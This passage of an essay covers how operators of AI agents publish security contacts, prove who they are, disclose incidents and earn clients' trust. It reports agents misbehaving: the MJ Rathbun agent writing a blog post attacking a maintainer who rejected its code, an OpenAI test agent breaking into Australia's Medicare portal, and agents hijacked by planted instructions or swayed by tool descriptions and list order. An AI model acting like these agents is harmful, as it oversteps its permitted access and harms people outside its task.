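A lawyer might advise against inviting reports, because some legal duties begin when a company becomes aware of a problem. Under EU data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours from that point to tell the regulator about a leak of personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour deadline for reporting exploited vulnerabilities also starts when the company becomes aware of them. A stored report can later become evidence that the company knew about a problem and did nothing.

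But a company can become aware of a leak without having a security address. Wiz messaged every DeepSeek address it could find, and a warning that reaches a support agent may well count as notice to the company. Without a security contact, the warning is more likely to sit with someone who doesn't realise that a deadline has started. Regulators also expect companies to take reasonable steps to detect leaks, so ignorance is a poor defence for a firm that made itself hard to reach.

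The lawyer's advice makes sense only for an operator that expects to receive reports and not act on them. An operator that intends to fix reported flaws has more time before the deadline, because it learns of each flaw sooner, perhaps before anyone has exploited it.

### A sum for a small operator

Whether publishing a security contact early is worthwhile depends on how much junk the address attracts and how much sooner it brings in genuine reports. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these effects for AI agents.

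Suppose an outsider finds one genuine flaw in the booking agent every two years, and a published contact cuts the time for the report to reach someone who can act on it from 30 days to two. That avoids 28 days of exposure every two years, or 14 days a year. Suppose the contact also attracts 60 worthless reports a year, which take 15 minutes each, or 15 hours in total. Publishing is worthwhile if avoiding a day of exposure is worth more to the firm than 15 ÷ 14 hours of staff time, or roughly one hour.

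The firm can estimate the expected loss from a day's exposure by multiplying the staff-hours needed to clean up a leak by the chance that someone exploits the flaw that day. If cleanup would take 200 staff-hours, the expected loss reaches one hour when that chance is 1 in 200. If it would take 20,000 hours, a chance of 1 in 20,000 is enough. An operator with many customers' records will easily pass this one-hour threshold, while one whose agent only gives opening hours probably won't.

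The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Junk, hours a year | Exposure saved, days a year | Cost of a day at which publishing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 14 | 1.1 staff-hours |
| Without a contact, one reporter in four gives up and the flaw stays open for a year | 15 | 56 | 0.3 staff-hours |
| Staff can dismiss junk in two minutes | 2 | 14 | 0.1 staff-hours |
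| The address attracts 600 junk reports | 150 | 14 | 10.7 staff-hours |
| Reporters would have got through in three days anyway | 15 | 0.5 | 30 staff-hours |
| Nobody reads the address, and reporters wait 35 days before trying another way | 0 | −2.5 | Publishing never pays |

The 30-day delay is the weakest assumption. It is close to the delay at Eurostar, which had a contact address, but it is much longer than the fastest professionals need when a flaw is alarming, and far too short for reporters who give up. For an agent that serves the public, the second row is probably more accurate than the first because the most likely reporters are customers, but the one-in-four figure is also a guess.

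The sum also includes only the operator's own costs. If a criminal uses a leaked passport or phone number, the customer bears much of the damage, and the operator may never hear about it. Including that harm lowers the threshold further. However, the 60 junk reports should include only the extra ones the address attracts, since some people would have sent theirs to customer support anyway.

### When not to publish one

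An operator shouldn't publish an address if nobody will read it. In a 2018 study of WordPress sites, Stock and colleagues found that owners who fixed the flaw after seeing the report had last updated their sites 60 days earlier on average, compared with 115 days for owners who didn't fix it. An address on an abandoned project may deliver a report to someone who has stopped caring about the project. The owner should take the agent offline or, if it is only code that other people copy, mark it as unmaintained so they know not to expect fixes.

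Publishing a security contact is also not worthwhile when the agent can do very little. If it has no memory, no access to accounts or private records, and no ability to send messages or spend money, most reports will be about odd answers, and a feedback button is enough. This can change quickly. Donald warned that Eurostar's chatbot would be a bigger risk once it could handle personal data or account details. An operator should publish the contact before connecting the agent to anything valuable, and include this step in the new feature's launch checklist.

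An agent that only employees use can rely on an internal contact, provided it doesn't write to outsiders or act on their accounts.

A large volume of junk reports is a weaker reason not to publish a security contact. The operator can first stop paying for reports, then raise the minimum standard for a report, then pay a platform to sort them. A famous company that gets thousands of worthless reports probably also has so many customers that each day a vulnerability stays unfixed is expensive.

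### Who should hold the address

A hobbyist with a job and two small children can't promise to answer a report within three working days. Someone else can monitor the contact address, but that person or company needs to be able to stop the agent or quickly reach someone who can.

| Who runs the agent or tool | Who should receive reports |
|---|---|
| A firm with at least two people who can switch the agent off | The firm |
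| One person whose agent runs on a hosting platform | The platform, with a copy to the owner |
| A volunteer who publishes code, such as an MCP server | The site that hosts the code, if it offers private reporting, as GitHub does |
| A supplier whose agent appears under another company's brand | The supplier, with a link on the brand's website |
| A small firm with many customers and no security staff | The firm, with a paid platform or a national coordinator as the second route |

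A hosting platform is a good security contact for a one-person operator because, while the owner is asleep, it can suspend an agent that is leaking data. It will also see when the same flaw affects several of its customers. Platforms may not want the work, and an owner might reasonably fear that the platform will suspend an agent over a false report. The platform could avoid most such suspensions by reproducing the reported behaviour before it acts, and by calling the owner first when nobody is in immediate danger.

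The link on the brand's website matters because many people won't have heard of the supplier. Carroll and Curry knew to write to both Paradox.ai and McDonald's, and McDonald's answered first, but an applicant who saw another person's details in a chat with Olivia would most likely have told the restaurant.

A coordinator is slower than a platform because it has to pass the report on and can't switch anything off. The evidence on such intermediaries is mixed. Stock and colleagues left them out of the 2018 experiment because earlier studies had found that many didn't forward reports. In the 2016 experiment, popular sites whose flaws were reported to coordinators had the highest fix rate of any group, at 17%, but the sample was too small to show that coordinators were the better route. A small operator can list a coordinator as a fallback, but should first ask what kinds of report it accepts.

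The hobbyist can then publish a short, honest note: "I run this service alone and read messages at weekends. If the service is showing people's private data, please also tell the hosting company at the address below. They can turn it off."

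## Identifying the operator behind an agent and holding it to account

The hobbyist's note only helps people who visit the hobbyist's website. Agents also turn up uninvited on other people's websites and in their code projects, and someone who has trouble with one there may know only how it describes itself.

Knowing who runs an agent involves four separate questions, and an operator can pass one and fail the next.

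| Question | What settles it | A case that passes this question and fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Does the operator give a name? | A name on the website, in the agent card or in the request | An agent card whose author simply typed "Stripe" as the provider |
| Has anyone checked the name? | An outside body or a cryptographic check ties the name to a company or a domain | DeepSeek in January 2025. Nobody doubted who ran it, but Wiz couldn't find the right person to tell about the open database |
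| Can outsiders reach the operator? | A message gets to someone who can change or stop the agent | The person behind an agent called MJ Rathbun, who came forward anonymously after the agent had attacked a volunteer in a blog post |
| Can anyone make the operator answer for the agent? | A court, regulator, platform or contract can make the operator explain, repair or pay | None, as this is the last question |

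### A verified name that misled

Ian Carroll, who later found the flaws at Paradox.ai, showed in 2017 how little a verified name can prove. According to Willison, in *Extended Validation is Broken*, Carroll spent $100 to set up a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and $77 on a web certificate for it. The payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, and US states register companies separately, so both could lawfully use the name.

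A web certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the site in the address bar. For an ordinary certificate, the applicant only has to show control of the domain. HITB's *Nope, this isn’t the HTTPS-validated Stripe website you think it is* reports that Carroll bought an "extended validation" certificate, for which the issuer also vets the applicant's legal identity. Apple's Safari browser then showed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the web address of Carroll's page.

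The issuer had checked that a company named Stripe, Inc existed and had asked for the certificate, but nobody had checked whether it was the Stripe that handles visitors' payments, which is what visitors wanted to know. The issuer revoked the certificate in March 2018, according to Sectigo's *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*, and Carroll protested publicly. Chrome and Firefox stopped showing company names in the address bar in 2019. The Kentucky company is now inactive and in bad standing, according to the Kentucky Secretary of State's *Stripe, Inc* record.

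The same trick would work on a person who picks an agent by its provider's name. An operator can make the trick harder by publishing its company number, place of registration and domain, and printing the same details on its invoices. A client can then check them against the details of the company it already deals with.

### A pseudonym with a deposit

An operator can also be accountable without giving a real name. Suppose someone known only as Heron runs an agent that reserves restaurant tables and pays the deposits. Heron has placed a $20,000 bond with an escrow company and agreed that an independent arbitrator can pay clients out of it. If the agent loses a client's $200, the client files a claim and gets the money back. That is better protection than many named companies offer, because the client doesn't have to sue.

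The bond covers 100 losses of $200, but one prompt injection could hit every client on the same night. If 1,000 clients lost $200 each, they would get back $20 each. The bond also deters Heron from running off only while the agent can't steal more than $20,000. And money doesn't help a client who needs to know which records leaked. If Heron refuses to hand over the logs, the arbitrator could take the whole bond but couldn't do more.

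A bond suits an agent that handles small sums under a fixed limit. The bond requires an escrow company and an arbitrator whom clients can identify and reach, so someone in the arrangement must still have a verified name.

### How a program can check a name

Software that visits a website normally describes itself in a line of text called a User-Agent string, which can contain anything the sender chooses. Some operators also publish the internet addresses their agents use, so that a website can check where a request came from. This check fails when an agent runs on a customer's own computer or shares its address with other people's software.

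Signed requests are harder to fake, and RFC 9421, an internet standard from 2024, defines how to sign them. For example, a company's personal assistant agent could sign its request to a salon booking firm for a haircut on Thursday.

1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.
2. The agent's software picks the parts of the request to protect, such as the type of request, the website and the page.
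3. It writes those parts out in a fixed format, and adds the time of signing, an expiry time and the name of the key.
4. It signs this text with the private key and sends the request with two extra headers. One lists the protected parts, and the other holds the signature.
5. The booking firm's server rebuilds the same text from the request it received, fetches the public key and checks the signature. If anyone changed a protected part on the way, the check fails.
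6. The server also checks that the signature hasn't expired, and decides whether it wants to deal with the owner of that key.

The text that the software signs would look like this:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": salonbooking.example
"@path": /appointments
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path");created=1796472000;expires=1796472060;keyid="assistant-1"
```

This signature is valid for 60 seconds. It protects the body of the request, which holds the customer's name and the time of the haircut, only if the software adds a fingerprint of the body to the list. The standard also doesn't specify how the server finds the public key. Web Bot Auth, the draft scheme for bots, solves this by having the agent send the address of its operator's keys.

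A valid signature shows whose key signed the request, but not that the operator wanted the request made. If a planted instruction hijacks the assistant, the software will sign the hijacked request like any other. The booking firm can still use the signature to identify which company to call.

A signed agent card lets a client check the agent it is about to use. The A2A protocol lets operators sign their cards but doesn't require it. The operator's software puts the card's contents into a standard form, so that differences in spacing don't affect the signature, and then signs the result. The signature helps most when the client got the card from a catalogue or another agent. It adds little if the client fetched the card directly from the operator's domain over an encrypted connection.

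In the MCP registry, each server's name starts with a domain written backwards, so the booking firm could publish one as "example.salonbooking/diary". To use that name, the firm has to prove it controls the domain, for example by adding a record to the domain's settings. A developer without a domain can log in through GitHub and publish under a GitHub username instead.

All of these methods tie an agent to a domain or an account, so a client can tell that it is dealing with the same operator as last month, which is often what it needs. But they don't identify a person or a company unless the operator adds that information, because anyone can buy a domain for a few dollars and many registrars hide the owner's details.

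### Few agents identify themselves

Operators of well-known agents had barely started using these methods at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 widely used agents using public information up to 31 December 2025. Only seven published stable User-Agent strings and address ranges that a website could check. Six explicitly used Chrome-like strings and home or local internet addresses, so that their traffic resembled a person's. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

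The researchers read documents and didn't test the agents, so some agents may identify themselves even if their public documentation doesn't mention it. The AI Agent Index website notes that there are no established standards for how agents should behave on the web. That hasn't changed much since, and the Web Bot Auth card is still a draft.

Some operators defend letting agents browse without identifying themselves. Perplexity, whose Comet browser can act for its user, argues that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant" when it fetches a page for someone. On this view, a website has no more right to know that an AI agent is acting for a user than that a human assistant is. Amazon disagreed and threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent.

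Perplexity's argument is reasonable for pages that anyone can read, but weaker when an agent logs in, buys things or posts, because a website that finds an agent misbehaving needs to know who operates it to report the fault. However, a website that can recognise agents can also block them all, and some shops would like to. As long as honest labelling gets agents blocked, operators have a reason to disguise them. Websites could change that by giving signed agents benefits such as higher request limits.

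### An agent that nobody claimed

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, turned it down. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. According to Willison (2026), in a post titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* after Shambaugh's own, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

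Shambaugh's follow-up, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the next few days. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written, and later admitted that they came from an AI tool. The agent was still active on GitHub, and nobody had claimed it.

The agent had a name and a working account where anyone could leave it a message, but none of this identified the person behind it. Shambaugh wrote that there was "zero traceability". That is true of what Shambaugh could find out, but GitHub hosted both the agent's account and its blog, so it could have suspended both and passed a message to whatever email address the owner had registered.

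The operator later came forward, still anonymously. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of a later post by Shambaugh, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator didn't explain why they left the agent running for six days after its attack on Shambaugh.

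Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether a person told the agent to write the post, because either way one person with a hundred agents could now harass thousands of people. That is right about the danger such agents pose, but whether a person gave the order matters a lot in deciding what the operator should answer for. Ordering a personal attack is worse than failing to supervise an agent. The evidence for either is in the operator's logs and instructions, so nobody can verify an anonymous operator's version of events.

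Even the operator may not have that evidence. OpenClaw, the software behind the agent, keeps the agent's personality in a file that the agent can edit. Unless the operator saves old versions, nobody can later tell which instructions the agent had on the day of an incident. Operators of such agents should keep dated copies of the file where the agent can't edit them.

### Hobbyists and dissidents

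Requiring every operator to publish a name would mostly expose the people who follow the rule. Rathbun's operator might have faced thousands of angry strangers over a hobby project, and someone who runs an agent that collects news their government censors could go to prison. A fraudster would invent a name, or spend a few hundred dollars on a company as Carroll did.

The usual reply is that a platform should hold the operator's identity and release it only for good cause. The public would see a pseudonym, and the hosting company, code site or model provider would know who is behind it. ChatGPT Agent already works roughly like this. A website that receives a signed request learns that it came from OpenAI, and OpenAI can work out which customer's account sent it.

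A platform also doesn't have to start by revealing the name. It can do three things, in this order:

- forward a complaint to the operator
- suspend the agent if the operator doesn't respond or the harm is serious
- give the name to a court or regulator that has a legal right to it

Shambaugh mainly needed the first two. Most people who complain about an agent want it to stop and don't need to know where its operator lives.

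This arrangement has three weaknesses. First, the platform may have checked nothing more than a throwaway email address, and proper identity checks cost money and shut out people without documents. Second, some operators don't depend on any one platform. Rathbun's operator ran the agent on their own virtual machine and split its work among several model providers, each of which presumably had billing details but saw only part of the agent's activity. Third, and worst for dissidents, "good cause" may turn out to be a court order from the government they are hiding from, and any stored list of names can leak.

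I think the objection defeats a rule that every operator must publish a name, but not one that someone must be able to reach the operator and stop the agent. A dissident's news agent can meet the second rule through a host in another country that forwards messages and never asks for a name. Further requirements should depend on what the agent can do. An agent that only reads public pages needs little more than a working contact. One that posts about people should run on a platform that can suspend it. An operator that holds other people's money or records should give its legal name, or at least post a bond if only small sums are at stake. EU data protection law already requires an organisation that collects people's data to tell them who it is, and a hobbyist who stores strangers' passport numbers has no good claim to an exception.

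### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

Rathbun's operator was a stranger, but the next case involved one of the world's best-known companies, and the victim still waited months to hear from it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine in an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

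| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
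| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have heard, nine days after the email | 92 |

OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor, but complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had given notice in an unacceptable way. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

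Despite the complaint about its email, OpenAI did what reporters are supposed to do. It found the published security contact, described the vulnerability and offered evidence. The agency began triage on the next working day, which is quick for a tip from a stranger. But OpenAI's own agent had exploited the weakness, so OpenAI was reporting an incident, and it described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff who sort an inbox by subject line could easily have put that behind something that looked more urgent.

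OpenAI also had better ways to get the government's attention. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story, says the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. An operator whose agent has broken into someone's system should both write to the security contact and telephone, and keep calling until a person confirms they understand. The government was slow too, but its nine-day delay matters less than OpenAI's 83 days.

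OpenAI easily passes the first three of the four questions, but the fourth is harder. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October. But HeadTopics says that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that notifying victims was at their own discretion, and that they would welcome a law requiring it.

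### How long operators take to tell people

Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI agents, keeps a public ledger of cases in which agents did harm that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the ledger held 59 incidents by 30 October, all between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the agent's first harmful action to a disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

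Manifold has an interest in making agents look dangerous, but its count may well make operators look better than they are. It covers only incidents that became public, so it leaves out any that operators kept quiet. Fortune (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. It reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

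The 70 days also include the time operators took to notice. In the Medicare case, 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the breach. A notification deadline can't shorten that delay, because the deadline usually runs from when the company finds out. Faster detection would shorten it, which is a reason to ask operators how often they review their agents' logs as well as how quickly they promise to give notice.

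OpenAI published its own rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, six days after its email to Australia. They cover behaviour that goes against a model's goals, instructions or safety limits. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and they include those where OpenAI may have to notify an outsider, so incidents with an outside victim are the most likely to have no deadline.

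### What the law requires

Governments have started to require reports of AI incidents, but a break-in like the one at Medicare mostly falls outside the rules.

| Rule | Who has to report | What they report | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or major disruption of critical infrastructure | National regulators, within 15 days of learning of the incident; 10 days for a death and 2 for the widest disruption |
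| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | "Critical safety incidents", mostly ones involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Australia's planned law | AI companies | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents | Not settled |

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, and its reporting duty has little effect without those rules. An operator in the EU should check which date applies to its system.

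Neither rule fits the Medicare case. An agent that researches health spending isn't obviously a high-risk system under the EU's definition, and the breach happened in Australia. Nobody was hurt, so it probably wasn't a critical safety incident under California's rule. More importantly, even if one of the rules had applied, it would have required OpenAI to tell a regulator, not Services Australia.

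Other reporting laws put the duty on the organisation that suffers the breach. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions new Australian laws that make firms disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and reports that the government may impose a similar duty on AI companies whose products break into other people's systems. That would fill a gap, since a victim can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

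Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the breach. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting deadlines, and they set no duty or start date. The government plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027 and create a regulator that can impose penalties. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" crime. It would apply to a model's developer if the model does harm and the developer didn't take reasonable steps to stop it, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

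That wording fits OpenAI, which built and ran the agent, but it fits the furniture shop badly. If the shop gave a rented model far too much access and the agent then broke into a supplier's system, the shop would be most at fault, but the offence as worded would apply to the model's developer. A law about agents also needs to cover operators.

The bill's drafters also have to decide whether to count near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats this as one of the main design choices, along with whether reporting is mandatory and whether reporters can stay anonymous. The Medicare breach was close to a near miss, and a law that counted only serious harm would not have covered it. The breach did little damage, but it showed that an agent could get into a government system without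 anyone there noticing.

Australia also expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. Without it, a company's lawyers might prefer to wait and see whether anyone notices. The protection should cover only the fine, so that victims can still claim their losses from a company that reported promptly.

An operator doesn't have to wait for any of these laws. Suppose the booking firm sends its agent to look up the opening hours of a shampoo wholesaler, and the agent gets into the wholesaler's order system. The firm could telephone the wholesaler and follow up with this:

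"On Tuesday 1 December, between 2.10 and 2.25 pm, our booking agent got into your order system through a page that didn't ask for a password. We had only asked it to look up your opening hours. It opened 12 orders, which include customers' names and phone numbers. We noticed on Thursday and switched the agent off. We have kept one copy of the log as evidence and can send it to you, with the model's version and the instructions we gave it. You can call either of the two people below at any hour. We will pay for the work of checking your system."

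## How clients decide whether to trust an agent service

The shampoo wholesaler learned how the booking firm behaves after an accident, but a salon owner thinking of hiring the firm has to judge it beforehand. The owner can't see whether anyone reads the agent's logs, installs updates or limits what the agent can reach, and every rival claims on its website that its service is secure. The owner therefore has to rely on signals, which are visible facts about an operator that may go along with care outsiders can't see.

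### Lemons and degrees

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Clients of agent services can face the same problem. Suppose a careful booking service is worth $100 a month to a salon and a careless one $40. If half the services are careful and the salon can't tell which, it will pay at most the average, $70. A careful operator with costs of $80 a month loses money at that price, so it either leaves the market or stops being careful. Soon only careless services remain and the price falls to $40, although salons would have paid $100 for a service they could tell was careful.

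In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of hiring, able workers find it easier to get a degree than less able ones do. Employers can therefore use the degree to pick out able workers, even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as less able workers don't find it worth the effort.

A disclosure policy is weak evidence that an operator is careful, because anyone can copy one in an hour. Answering security mail within three days, all year round, is stronger evidence, because a careful firm already has someone on duty, while a careless firm would have to hire someone.

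### What one more fact is worth

Suppose the salon owner has no idea whether an operator is careful and starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The owner then finds a disclosure policy on the operator's website. If 80% of careful operators publish one and 40% of careless ones do, careful operators are twice as likely to have a policy, so the odds double to 2 to 1, or about 67%. The percentages here and in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

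| What the owner finds | Share of careful operators | Share of careless operators | Chance that this one is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| A policy, when careless operators copy a template | 80% | 75% | 52% |
| No policy | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| A policy, then an answer to a test message within three days | 90% answer | 30% answer | 86% |
| A policy, then no answer within three days | 10% don't answer | 70% don't answer | 22% |

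The policy in the second row could be word for word the same as the one in the first. It is weaker evidence only because more careless firms have one. The last two rows start from the 67% in the first row, or odds of 2 to 1. An answer triples those odds to 6 to 1, and silence divides them by seven.

The calculation treats the policy and the answer as separate clues. If the careless firms that publish policies are also the ones that answer their mail, the answer adds less. Operators can also set an AI agent to answer the security inbox. If 80% of careless operators did that, an answer would raise the owner's estimate only from 67% to 69%. It is therefore better to ask for something that a careless firm doesn't have, such as the name and phone number of the person who can switch the agent off on a Sunday. The owner can then call the number. The question should also be genuine, because an invented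 vulnerability report would waste a careful operator's time.

Whether a 67% chance that the operator is careful is high enough depends on what the salon could lose. Suppose a careful operator has a 2% chance of leaking the salon's customer list in any year and a careless one 10%. A leak would cost the salon $20,000, and the agent saves it $800 a year. The expected loss is $933 a year at 67%, which is more than the agent saves, and $629 at 86%, which is less. The owner could instead give the agent only first names and phone numbers, since limiting access is often easier than finding out whom to trust. If that cut the cost of a leak to $5,000, the agent would be worth having even at 52%, where the expected loss is $294 a year.

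### A seal that worse sites were likelier to hold

Website owners have bought trust seals since the 1990s. The best-known came from TRUSTe, which certified sites' privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, used the same reasoning as the table: a seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones.

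Edelman judged which sites were trustworthy using data on about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board Edelman served on. SiteAdvisor's programs gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail sent to that address. They also installed the software that sites offered and checked it for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal, so a visitor who thought a site was 50% likely to be trustworthy should have lowered that estimate to 31% on seeing the seal.

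The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail the tests in more ways. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and the applicants paid its fees. TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. A bad site could therefore get the seal about as easily as a good one, and probably needed it more.

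TRUSTe's seal was once more reliable. All 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 passed SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 failed. Edelman suggests that some visitors learn slowly, so bad sites could benefit for years from the reputation that the first members earned.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. TRUSTe also had no rule against sending a lot of email, so a site could follow its rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But a visitor who saw the seal was unlikely to know what the rules did not cover.

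A rival seal, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, which is too few to show that the seal worked. Among sites with forms or downloads, the comparison went against the seal, but that result was not statistically significant either. BBBOnLine had issued just 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new ones. Checking applicants properly is slow, which makes it hard to offer a seal that is both informative and common.

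### A name that visitors didn't miss

Even an accurate trust signal doesn't help people who ignore it. Carroll's "Stripe, Inc" showed that the company name in a browser's address bar could mislead. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) tested whether visitors used the name at all. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid company names from 1% of Chrome users and compared that group with another 1% who still saw the names.

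People behaved almost identically with and without the name. They stayed on the sites as long, submitted forms about as often (43.5% of visits in both groups) and were just as willing to let Chrome fill in their card details. On one of the 20 most visited sites, people who couldn't see the name opened slightly fewer pages. The clearest difference was that people clicked on the security details beside the address on 0.25% of page loads with the name and 0.02% without it. They rarely did anything after opening the details, so some of those clicks may have been accidental.

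In a separate survey, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC. Some saw a wrong country code beside the company's name, such as Russia's or Mexico's. At most 8% of any group remarked on it. One participant wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." People felt about as comfortable logging in whichever code they saw.

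Chrome moved the name into a menu later that year, a change O'Brien (2019) announced in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators*. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info* acknowledges that no single study proves the name useless. The field experiment also covered only genuine sites, so it couldn't show whether a missing name would have warned someone who had landed on a fake site with an odd address. Still, it is strong evidence that most people won't notice when a reassuring sign is missing. The same is probably true of a missing security contact, so a client who cares about one has to look for it.

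### What AI companies publish

For the best-known agents, a client can start with the AI Agent Index, which covers 30 agents as of the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 had a bug bounty or a disclosure programme. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

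The Index covers only what developers made public, so these figures don't show how many ran tests. The 30 agents are also among the world's most prominent, and one in three vendors in the Edinburgh study had no reporting channel. A programme is therefore only a mild point in a famous company's favour. Published test results are rarer, so they are a better way to tell operators apart.

Clients should check what the tests covered. Leon Staufer, who led the Index, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by reporting on the underlying model. But an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. The furniture shop could truthfully advertise that its model had passed every test, even if its agent could still email one customer's address to another.

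The Index also shows how openness can count against a company. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent for which the researchers found information in all eight safety categories, but it was also one of eight agents with known security incidents or concerns.

Business buyers say they care about evidence. Okta's *Survey* (2026) of 150 respondents concluded that companies want to automate but not at the expense of security. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying* describes buyers as "far less forgiving of claims without proof". Okta sells security for AI agents, so its conclusion suits its business, and buyers who say they value security may not check for it. The participants in the Chrome survey also spoke approvingly of security signs, but hardly any of them noticed the wrong country code.

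### When the client is a program

The client choosing a tool or service is increasingly an AI agent. These agents mostly read what the seller has written, though they could in principle check every operator every time.

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that offered models two identical tools and changed only the description of one. With "actively maintained" added to the description, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 80% of cases and the other in 19%. With a claim that Google had developed it, the figures were 67% and 47%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, also favoured the maintained tool, but Google's name did not affect its choice. Maintenance and a reputable developer are sensible things to look for, but the only evidence for either in this experiment was a sentence that anyone could have written.

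List order also affects what agents choose. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), moving one product from eighth place in a list to first made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about seven times as likely to pick it. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared 17 models with people. Changes in order, ratings, prices and nudges shifted people's choices by 4 to 10 percentage points and some models' choices by more than 90 points.

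Stronger models resist crude tricks better. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which shopping agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Restaurants that claimed awards they hadn't won got extra orders from weaker models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every form of manipulation the researchers tried. But all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, so a business gained more by answering quickly than by making a better offer.

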